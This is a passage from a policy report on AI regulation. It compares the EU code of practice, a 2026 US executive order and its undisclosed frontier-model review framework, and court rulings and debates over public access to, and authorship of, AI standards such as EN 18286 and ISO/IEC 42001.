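4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model.
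5. It gives the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of launch.
6. It reports serious incidents, within two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and within longer periods for other harms.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the code leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could test whether their models help with biological weapons and set different limits on how much help is acceptable. But a signatory cannot leave biological weapons out of its assessment, and it must explain its decision to a regulator.

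### Who signed, and what the others must show

More than two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

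A provider that rejects the code still has the same legal duties, and the code still serves as a benchmark for it. Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act require a provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that the provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

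Until a harmonised standard is published, a provider that signs the code may "rely on" its adherence to demonstrate compliance. This gives it less legal protection than the presumption of conformity that a cited harmonised standard would provide. If the Commission doubts that a signatory's tests for cyberattacks were good enough, the signatory can show that it followed the code, which is good evidence, but the Commission does not have to rebut a presumption that the signatory complied.

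Signing the code still has considerable practical benefit. The Commission has said that for signatories it will focus on whether they keep to the code, so companies that sign know roughly what officials will ask. Under Article 101, the Commission also takes commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined for breaching the Act, but not merely for breaking a promise in the code. The powers are four months old, which is too little time for a contested case to finish, so the Commission's view of what counts as "adequate" outside the code remains largely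 untested.

### The US order of June 2026

The US framework comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Section 3 directs security agencies and the Treasury to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The same agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive it early.

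The access period runs for up to 30 days before the developer's planned release of the model to these trusted partners. Many summaries shorten this to 30 days before release, but the public may wait longer if only the partners can use the model at first.

The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It sets no penalty for staying out of the framework. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, presents the framework as a formal version of what the industry was already doing. OpenAI, for example, had a programme giving trusted cybersecurity defenders access to models before wider release.

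### Two releases that the government restricted

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which is how the bureau tells a company that one of its products falls under export controls. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sharing Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including those it employed. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Because it could not check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

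The bureau had never before used this power to control access to a model, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court brief from a non-profit suing for the framework's text. An undisclosed set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July.

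In the meantime, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was doing so at the government's request, but that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). By 8 July the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch, according to a news report at the time.

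### What is known about the federal tests

Officials finished the framework on schedule and presented it to selected companies at the White House on 4 August. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, whose developers do not release the underlying files, if the models have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The sources said the framework does not clearly define either condition.

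During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, the developer's employees have limited access to it, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. Reviewing a model this late shows officials roughly what the public will get, but it leaves the developer little time to fix a serious problem. It also does not address risks from the company's own use of the model in the months before the review.

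No public document describes the tests, the scores that trigger concern or what happens if a model does badly. The order classifies the cyber benchmark, which would probably be less useful if attackers could study it, but that does not explain why the rest of the framework is secret. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so even a complete account of it might not show whether officials test for biological weapons or loss of control.

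Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, also asks in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to the United Kingdom, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models.

Protect Democracy has tried to obtain the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Screenshots in Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) show that the first release, in September, was 132 pages long and almost entirely redacted. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. One was a seven-page document from 31 July entitled "Voluntary AI Framework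 for Covered Models". The government cited several exemptions, including the one for classified information, even though an unnamed White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified.

### The role of NIST's AI centre

Before the order, the government worked with developers on testing mainly through NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden and signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar arrangements in May 2026. Developers give the centre versions of their models with some safeguards reduced or switched off, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them.

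The order does not name CAISI. It tells the lead agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce through NIST's director, which gives the centre an advisory role at most. The centre may have more influence in practice. Before the August meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, and CAISI had been running many of these evaluations.

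The choice of agency affects whether the tests can become a standard. NIST normally publishes its methods and revises them after comments, so a law or contract could later refer to them, but it could not easily refer to a classified NSA benchmark. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership, has argued that such oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

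### Is this licensing in practice?

Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step does. The government decides which models need review, who gets them early and, in the case of GPT-5.6, when the public can have them. Developers that might decline have seen what happened to Anthropic. In Conner's view, the word "voluntary" in the order means little because the government can remove a model from the market within hours.

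People with very different politics have concluded that the programme is involuntary in practice. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and treats the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, using similar words.

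However, no statute requires anyone to take part, so a developer that releases a model without offering it to the government breaks no law, unlike a doctor who treats patients without a license. Leading developers also shared models with CAISI for almost two years before the export-control letter, so at least some of their cooperation was not a response to that threat. Nolan says the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement. According to an analysis at Just Security, courts would quickly block a permit requirement that had no plausible basis in statute.

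This last argument protects developers less than it appears to. A court can strike down a permit rule, but it is much harder to sue over a request that a company has accepted. Export controls have a statutory basis, though it may not extend this far, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. A company that sued might also lose weeks of sales before a judge ruled.

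The argument for licensing also has a weakness. Officials could not have been punishing Anthropic for refusing the framework, because they finished it seven weeks after the letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the cause was the administration's long-running dispute with the company over military uses of Claude. If so, the episode shows that the government can withdraw a model, but not that it will do so whenever a developer stays out of the programme. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review since August, so the consequences of refusing are unknown.

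A rough calculation shows why that uncertainty matters. Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in 10 million a day. Holding it back for the full 30 days would cost 300 million, while losing it for 19 days, as Anthropic did, would cost 190 million. On lost sales alone, the company would do better to launch at once, even if it knew the model would then be shut down for 19 days. But nobody at Anthropic knew on 12 June how long the shutdown would last. A shutdown also breaks products that customers have already built on the model, and a developer can use part of a 30-day wait to prepare its launch. A cautious company that cannot estimate the penalty will tend to cooperate.

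"Licensing" is therefore too strong as a legal description, but the framework is probably binding in practice for the few developers with models near the threshold. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside it. It also excludes open models, whose files anyone can download, including the leading Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. The exclusion is odd on safety grounds, because a developer cannot withdraw an open model after releasing it, as it could a closed one. Nolan reports that some makers of open models are also unhappy, because they fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

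### What a public text changes

| Point | EU code of practice | US federal framework |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Public since July 2025 | Withheld |
| Duty behind it | Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act | None |
| Models covered | For safety and security, those with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Closed models that officials judge advanced and risky |
| Dangers to assess | Four named, others as identified | Cyber capabilities; any others unpublished |
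| If a company declines | It must show other adequate means | No stated consequence |
| Challenging the outcome | The EU's Court of Justice can review fines | The order creates no enforceable rights |

A company can ask its engineers and lawyers to check its practices against the EU code. They may find, for instance, that it has never had outsiders test a model for cyberattack risks. The company can fix this before launch or prepare an argument that its own tests are enough. If the Commission later objects, both sides can refer to the same text. This narrows the dispute, though the code does not specify how much risk the AI Office will accept.

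According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies in the process get the details of the US framework. Even they may not know the benchmark or the score that counts as dangerous. A start-up that expects its next model to cross the threshold therefore has to decide whether to take part before it knows the terms. Officials can also treat two similar models differently without outsiders being able to tell. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could use this position to extract concessions from developers, including over what a model may say. Chinese developers, by contrast, have a legal duty to file but can read the test they are expected to pass.

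Secrecy also keeps the framework from gaining force through public routes such as state law. Illinois and other states can let developers follow a federal guidance document instead of meeting some state duties, but a state agency would struggle to determine that a document is equivalent to state law if the agency cannot read it.

Some critics want Congress to make the reviews compulsory. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, praises the order's structure but faults it for leaving participation optional. Conner, who objects to the power the president already has, also wants legislation, which would let the executive branch restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a statute would impose more on developers than the order formally does, but they would know what the government could require and could challenge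 it if it went further.

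## Must the public be able to read a standard that binds them?

The US government withholds its framework for testing advanced models. Standards bodies publish their texts but usually charge for them. DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists the German version of EN 18286, the quality management standard for the EU's AI Act, from €149.80. ISO (2023) charges 225 Swiss francs for the 51-page ISO/IEC 42001. These prices are small for a company preparing to comply, but they matter more to a rejected job applicant, a journalist or a student who wants to know what the company was supposed to do.

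Standards bodies own the copyright in their standards and earn part of their income by selling them. This is ordinary publishing as long as a standard is only advice. Once a law refers to the standard, selling it conflicts with the rule of law, which requires that people can read the rules they must obey and the rules that protect them.

### How standards became part of EU law

In *Fra.bo* (2012), the DVGW, a private German association for the gas and water industry, had cancelled an Italian manufacturer's certificate for a copper water-pipe fitting because the company had not shown that the sealing ring could survive 3,000 hours in boiling water. German law presumed that certified fittings met its requirements, and almost all German customers bought only certified ones. The EU's Court of Justice held that the rules on free movement of goods, which normally restrain governments, also applied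 to the DVGW because it effectively controlled access to the German market. The case did not concern public access to standards, but it showed that the Court would consider a standard's practical effect even if the standard was formally voluntary.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of the crushed rock beneath the floors of a Dublin youth centre. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the builder had spent €1.55 million on repairs after the floors cracked. The two sides disagreed about a harmonised standard for such rock, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text that a private body had written. The Court said it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law". It added that the standard did not bind the Irish courts on how to prove a breach of contract,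 so a text can be part of EU law and still be optional.

On this reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law when the European Commission cited it on 14 October 2026. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission accepted the principle only for standards that have been cited. It argued that before citation, a standard has no legal effect and the public has no special claim to read it.

### The cigarette case, first round

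The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) traces the next dispute to 2018, when a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the food safety authority to make sure filter cigarettes stayed within the EU's limits for tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. An EU directive requires laboratories to measure these emissions by methods in named ISO standards. The foundation objected that the ISO method does not sufficiently account for smokers covering part of the filter. ISO sold the standards, and the EU had never published them in the Official Journal.

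In February 2022 the Court ruled that the directive allowed only the ISO method. But it held that a standard made mandatory by an EU law binds the general public only if the EU has published the standard itself. The standard could still bind manufacturers, because they could get the official text through national standards bodies. The Rotterdam District Court then decided that the ISO method could not be enforced against the foundation and was inconsistent with the directive. The authority and several tobacco companies appealed.

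This result protected the public from an unpublished rule, but it was awkward because the same cigarette could pass under the method that bound its maker and fail under a method that the foundation proposed and a court accepted.

### The toy case

In 2018 two campaigning organisations, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel from coated objects. CircleID's *A Landmark Standards Human Rights Judgment* (2024) puts the price of access at nearly €1,200. According to *Is It Really All about the Money*, an academic article on the case, the Commission refused because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN, which held the copyright. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

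The Court of Justice reversed this on 5 March 2024. The EU's law on access to documents lets the Commission withhold a text to protect commercial interests, unless there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. The Court found such an interest because the Commission had given the standards legal effect by citing them. IBF Solutions' *ECJ ruling* explains that people therefore needed to read them to check whether a product complied with the law. The ruling applies to voluntary standards as well as compulsory ones, since toy makers were free to ignore the toy standards, just as AI companies are free to ignore EN 18286.

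The two sides drew different conclusions. In a press release reported by Euronews (2024), the applicants' lawyers claimed that the outcome would require a "full reset" of European standardisation. CEN and CENELEC answered, in Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), that the Court had declined to follow its Advocate General, an adviser who had proposed excluding harmonised standards from copyright. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for legal scholars, it was still unclear whether the EU now had to publish standards in full or only release them on request, and whether copyright in them survived.

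In the first practical response, national standards bodies in 34 countries agreed to open read-only portals. At first these held only the four standards from the case, according to Danish Standards' *Public access portal related to case C-588/21 P is now accessible* (2024). By then, six years after the original request, three of the four had been withdrawn.

### The judgment of April 2026

The cigarette dispute returned to the Court of Justice as case C-155/24, which the Grand Chamber decided on 21 April 2026. The Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026) explains that the judges treated access to a standard and its enforceability as separate matters.

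They held that the public must be able to read ISO standards that EU law makes mandatory, and that this access must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". When someone like the foundation asks for such a standard, the public interest in disclosure prevails over the standards body's intellectual property. The EU must pay for creating that access.

The foundation lost on enforceability. All the parties had read the official text, so none of them could demand another way of measuring emissions on the ground that the Official Journal had never printed the standards. This appears to soften the 2022 ruling, since the EU's failure to publish a standard no longer exempts someone who has actually had access to it. The foundation won free access to the measurement method, but the method stays in place even though the foundation considers it inadequate.

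The directive left no choice of method, so its reference to the standards was exclusive. The operative part of the ruling, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Case C-155/24, Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), covers only the ISO standards named in that directive. The AI Act's references are looser, because harmonised standards are optional. A standards body could therefore argue that the duty of free access does not extend to EN 18286. The Court also tied the EU's duty to pay to cases where the legislature "imposes obligations" through standards.

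The argument for extending it seems stronger. The 2024 judgment already required disclosure of optional standards, and it relied on the same principle, that people must be able to check whether others obey the law. If a job applicant complains to an authority about a hiring tool whose maker follows EN 18286, the authority will presume that the maker complies, at least on the points the standard covers. The applicant can hardly rebut that presumption without knowing what the standard requires. The case is stronger still for biometric systems, because a provider that departs from the harmonised standards must hire an outside assessor. A court that followed the reasoning in *Fra.bo* might see little difference between that arrangement and a mandatory reference.

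The standards bodies treat the ruling as applying beyond tobacco. *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* says that it clarifies access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. It also stresses that the Court "does not pronounce itself" on whether copyright exists. This is accurate, and copyright would still let the standards bodies stop a competitor from reprinting and selling a standard. But copyright is worth much less to a publisher that can no longer charge people for reading. Clarke-Williams (2026), in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*, noted that ISO might have to open many of its standards.

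### The lawsuit by ISO and IEC

Before that judgment, on 6 December 2024, ISO and IEC had sued the Commission in the General Court over a decision of 27 September 2024 that granted access to harmonised standards. Many European standards reproduce ISO or IEC texts, so releasing one also releases the international text. The two organisations want the court to annul the parts of the decision that cover their work.

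According to IBF Solutions, they mainly argue that the Commission breached their property rights under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights without fair compensation, and failed to consult them first. They also complain that the Commission never examined whether the public interest in reading harmonised standards applies to international ones, or whether disclosure could harm the EU's international relations (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025).

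The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet. The April judgment weakens the argument that international standards deserve separate treatment, because it concerned ISO standards and found a public interest in disclosing them. It has little effect on the complaint about consultation. ISO and IEC could win on that point even if they lose on everything else, but the Commission might then only have to consult them and decide again.

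The lawsuit matters more for any later AI standard that adopts an ISO text than for EN 18286, which JTC 21 wrote for the AI Act. The European rulings do not currently cover ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission has not cited it under the AI Act.

### Who would pay for free standards?

The standards bodies' main practical argument against free access is financial. IBF Solutions warns that free access would cost national bodies income and could affect the financing of technical committees. The Commission could fill the gap, but it would probably gain influence over the standards it paid for. Employers pay for most experts' time, so sales mainly fund the organisations that run the process. That work would still need funding, and the April judgment does not indicate how much the EU would owe.

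Letting people read standards for free need not end sales, however. A company that follows a standard wants a copy it can search, annotate and share with its auditors, and a read-only portal allows none of this. The best evidence on lost sales comes from the United States, where a non-profit has posted standards online for many years.

### The American copyright cases

When a federal rule incorporates a standard, US law requires the standard to be "reasonably available", but it doesn't have to be free. American courts have therefore dealt with access mostly in copyright cases, where they decide whether posting a standard online infringes its copyright.

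Peter Veeck paid $72 for a set of model building codes and posted them on his website about north Texas as the law of Anna and Savoy, two small towns that had adopted them. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that he could, because the codes became law when the towns enacted them and nobody can own the law. The organisation that wrote the codes kept its copyright in them as models, and the court distinguished codes written for adoption as law from standards that a law merely mentions. ISO/IEC 42001 looks more like the second kind, because ISO and IEC wrote it for organisations to use. In 2024 the same court applied *Veeck* to Canadian model codes that had become law in Canada.

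The Supreme Court later focused more on who wrote a text. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), it held that legislators cannot claim copyright in what they write as part of their duties, even notes without legal force. This reasoning gives *Veeck* limited support because private committees, rather than legislators, write the standards.

*ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023) involved the same non-profit as the European toy case. It had posted hundreds of standards that government rules incorporated by reference, and three standards bodies sued. The federal appeals court in Washington held that non-commercial posting of incorporated standards was "fair use", an exception to copyright, without deciding whether incorporation ends copyright. The court considered the evidence of financial harm weak. The non-profit had been posting incorporated standards for 15 years, and the standards bodies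 had produced no economic analysis showing that this hurt their sales. This makes the worst predictions of financial harm harder to believe, but it does not prove that free access is harmless, since a little-known website may attract few of a publisher's customers.

Fair use depends on the facts, so a business that posts standards runs a greater risk. But in October 2024 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to order UpCodes, a commercial website for builders, to take down ASTM standards that building codes incorporate. ASTM appealed. Both cases protect only the person who posts a standard. They do not require an agency or a standards body to give anyone a copy, whereas the European rulings require the Commission to do so.

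Standards bodies have asked Congress for the Pro Codes Act, which would preserve copyright in a standard after a government incorporates it into law, as long as the publisher lets people read it online for free. A majority of the House of Representatives supported the bill in July 2024, but it fell short of the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required. Sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, and it does not appear to have become law. The bill would guarantee that people can read incorporated standards, which current law does not. But the publisher would control the only lawful free copy, and a researcher would need the publisher's permission to search a thousand incorporated standards at once.

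For AI, the conflict between copyright and public access is still mostly hypothetical. NIST publishes its AI documents for free, and works by federal employees carry no copyright in the United States. The conflict would arise if a federal rule incorporated ISO/IEC 42001. It has already arisen in a weaker form in Colorado, whose original AI act offered companies a defence based partly on that standard. A resident who wanted to know what the defence involved had to buy the standard, and it is uncertain whether the fair use ruling would protect someone who posted it online.

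### Free publication in China

China's Standardization Law requires the authorities to publish mandatory standards free of charge, and says the state "promotes" free publication of recommended ones (Article 17). The National Copyright Administration drew a similar distinction in 1999, when it advised that mandatory standards have the character of law, whereas copyright protects recommended standards.

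Anyone is therefore entitled to read the labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, for free. The law gives a weaker assurance of free access to GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard that shapes the tests for filing a chatbot, but in practice the public can read that one too. The authorities issued it in April 2025, and TC260 put the text online on 30 June, four months before it took effect. A chatbot developer in China can consult the test for free, but the finished question banks belong to the companies that write them.

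International copyright limits this openness. China's official platform normally omits the full text of recommended standards that adopt ISO or IEC documents, including GB/T 45081-2024, the Chinese edition of ISO/IEC 42001. Readers in China therefore have to buy this management standard, as readers in Germany and Switzerland do, although they can read the standard that China wrote for itself for free.

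### Can a member of the public read EN 18286 free?

| Document | Listed price | Free access |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 (EU) | From €149.80, German version | By request to the Commission, or in some libraries |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | CHF 225 from ISO; from €161.20 for the German version | Sample online; full text in some libraries |
| NIST AI RMF (US) | None | Full text online |
| GB 45438-2025 (China) | None to read it | Full text online, by law |
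| GB/T 45654-2025 (China) | None to read it | Full text online |

The price of the German ISO/IEC 42001 comes from DIN (2026). If the five other main standards for the AI Act cost as much as EN 18286, anyone who wants to follow the whole system will pay about €900 for the six, not counting any supporting standards.

The surest way to read EN 18286 for free is to ask the Commission for it. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it has "an obligation to disclose standards that form part of EU law", and EN 18286 has been part of EU law since October. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer and can take 15 more in exceptional cases, so a reader may wait about six weeks. EU citizens have the right to ask, as do people and companies based in the EU. The institutions can also answer others, as they did Public.Resource.Org, but a developer in Kenya or Brazil can't count on an answer.

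Danish Standards says that people can read all its standards at the Royal Library in Copenhagen and Aarhus, at a technical university, or at its own office by appointment. This is free, but of little use to someone who lives far away.

It is less clear whether the read-only portals now include EN 18286. The public page of the Swedish portal, SIS's *Portal for read-only access to national adoptions of specific harmonized European standards*, gives the terms and a registration form but does not list the standards available. Registered users may read the standards but may not download, print or distribute them unless the law allows it. *SIST*, a guide to Slovenia's portal from the Slovenian library NUK, describes similar limits. Both portals also reserve the rights to text and data mining, so a researcher who wanted to use software to compare EN 18286 with companies' published policies would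 first need an exception in copyright law.

A portal like this would probably satisfy the demand for free access, but it is more doubtful that the access is "effective". Readers can check on a screen what clause 9.5 requires on serious incidents, but a screen is a poor way to work through a long technical document with a lawyer. Under the terms, access may also change.

Free copies of the draft are easier to find than free copies of the final standard. iTeh Standards shows a sample of the October 2025 draft that includes its introduction and definitions, and a website of the Greek standards body displays text from CEN-CENELEC's enquiry version. Neither is safe to rely on, because the draft carries a warning that it may change without notice, and someone who quoted it in a complaint might cite a clause that is not in the final standard.

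Outsiders also can't see how the text changed during drafting. The Commission says it must refuse requests for unfinished drafts, experts' contributions and minutes, because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. That reason is understandable for drafts, since the standards bodies sell the finished product, but it is weak for minutes, which they don't sell. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but by then the experts have usually been working on the text for years.

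## Who writes these standards, and who answers for them?

EN 18286 names the committee that prepared it, but not the people or companies that took part. The preface to GB/T 45654-2025 lists 41 organisations and 84 people as participants, but does not match the people to their employers.

### The drafters of the Chinese standard

The preface to the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard lists companies, state bodies and universities:

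| Type of organisation | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 23 | 56% | Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek |
| State institutes, laboratories and agencies | 10 | 24% | China Electronics Standardization Institute, State Information Center |
| Universities | 8 | 20% | Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan |

Some of these organisations could be classified differently. China Mobile and a security subsidiary of China Telecom count here as companies but belong to state-owned groups, and two of the state institutes are part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The list contains no consumer association, trade union or independent rights group.

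The companies have different interests. Topsec and Sangfor, for example, sell cybersecurity products and might gain from strict requirements that a chatbot developer would rather avoid. The list also does not show who had the most say over the text. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body that runs TC260's secretariat, is listed first and probably had more influence than a single company further down.

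### How many members of JTC 21 work for industry?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory tried to compile one for *Bias baked in* (2025). Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee, and added others whom colleagues or conference pages described as members. Of the 143 people they found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies (55 percent together). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16 percent) and 13 from civil society (9 percent).

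The group concedes that its list is incomplete but sees no reason to expect bias. The list may overrepresent consultants, though, because they have a commercial reason to advertise committee work on LinkedIn and civil servants do not. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the membership at more than 200. If the committee had exactly 200 members, the share from corporations and consultancies would be between 39 percent, if the 78 people on the list were the only ones, and 68 percent, if everyone missing from the list also came from industry.

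The Commission nonetheless accepted in that reply that industry was the majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had sent to members in March 2025. The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, since a self-employed consultant could be an "independent" in one and part of industry in the other. The Commission gave no response rate for the questionnaire, and the full results are on an internal platform.

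CEN and CENELEC's reply to the Ombudsman was mainly about procedure. They pointed to the public enquiry, a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers, and said these efforts went beyond usual practice. They did not provide a breakdown of members by employer.

A headcount is a rough guide to influence. National standards bodies cast the votes after consulting committees at home, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that two of the 89 members of the British AI committee came from civil society, and that 30 of the 52 Dutch members came from industry. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. This is an anecdote, but the confidentiality rules make better evidence hard to find.

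Large companies do not always get the standard they want. According to an expert the group interviewed, US technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act. The Commission judged it unsuitable, partly because ISO treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risk to people. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. The dispute reportedly delayed the start of that work by more than a year.

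### How NIST consulted

NIST's own staff decide what the AI RMF contains, without needing a committee's votes. NIST asked for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December and released full drafts in March and August 2022. It also held public workshops and posted the comments it received, so outsiders could compare a company's requests with the next draft.

This made the drafting easier to follow than JTC 21's. But commenters had no vote and no right of appeal, and the White House could later tell NIST to remove whole subjects. Private committees are better protected from such political instructions.

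### The case against leaving rights to committees

The best-known objection to the European system comes from *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius. They argued that the real rule-making under the Act would probably happen in standardisation. Most companies will follow the standards, so whoever writes them decides much of what the Act's broad requirements mean in practice. They doubted that CEN and CENELEC were suited to this, because these bodies had little experience with fundamental rights, civil society found it hard to take part, and the European Parliament had no binding veto over the result.

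The objection depends on whether the details are really technical. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that even choosing a method for measuring risk is political, and that some methods are incompatible with protecting fundamental rights.

Suppose a hiring tool screens 10,000 qualified applicants, 1,000 of whom have a disability. It wrongly rejects 20 percent of the disabled applicants and 4 percent of the others, which is 560 people, or 5.6 percent of all applicants. The tool would pass a standard that limited the error rate to 6 percent for all applicants together, but it would fail badly if the same limit applied to each group. A statistician can calculate the error rates, but statistical expertise can't settle which of them a society should use to judge whether the tool is acceptable.

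### Do the replies answer it?

Defenders of the system reply that standards need experts. DIGITALEUROPE's *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025), a paper from the technology industry's lobby group in Brussels, argues that separating law-making from standard-setting lets industry-led standards keep pace with innovation. This is a good answer for most of EN 18286, which covers tasks such as planning tests, controlling changes and reporting incidents. People who have run quality systems are more likely than members of parliament to know which procedures work for these tasks.

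Experts in machine learning can say how many questions a test needs to give a reliable score, and how to phrase them so that a model cannot pass by luck. But their expertise does not settle whether the pass mark in GB/T 45654-2025 should tolerate one unacceptable answer in ten.

Another reply is that the legislature keeps the important decisions. Article 17 of the AI Act supports this, since it lists 13 elements that a provider's quality system must contain, and EN 18286 mostly elaborates on them. The draft standard also defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, which leaves the committee little room to invent its own goals.

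The reply will be weaker for the standards still to come. Article 9 requires the risk that remains after safeguards to be "acceptable" without defining the word, so the risk management standard will have to address that. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that this standard must cover fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and cites an analysis by the Commission's research centre that found this combination unique among EU product standards. A committee could set limits itself or require companies to set and justify their own, and either choice affects how much protection people get.

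In China, the government made more of the value choices than the committee did. The 31 risks in GB/T 45654-2025 follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures on generative AI almost item by item, from subversion and separatism to trade secrets and privacy. But Article 4 bans several kinds of content outright, whereas a model passes the standard if no more than 10 percent of its sampled answers contain a listed risk. Some tolerance is unavoidable, since no developer can guarantee a perfect chatbot, but the committee made a policy decision about how much to allow. Seven government agencies issued the Interim Measures, so the national legislature decided neither the list of risks nor the 10 percent limit.

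The third common reply is that consumers, workers and civil society take part. In Europe this is more than a formality. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the start. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that people outside the committees can also comment on a draft during its public enquiry, even if they do not belong to a national standards body.

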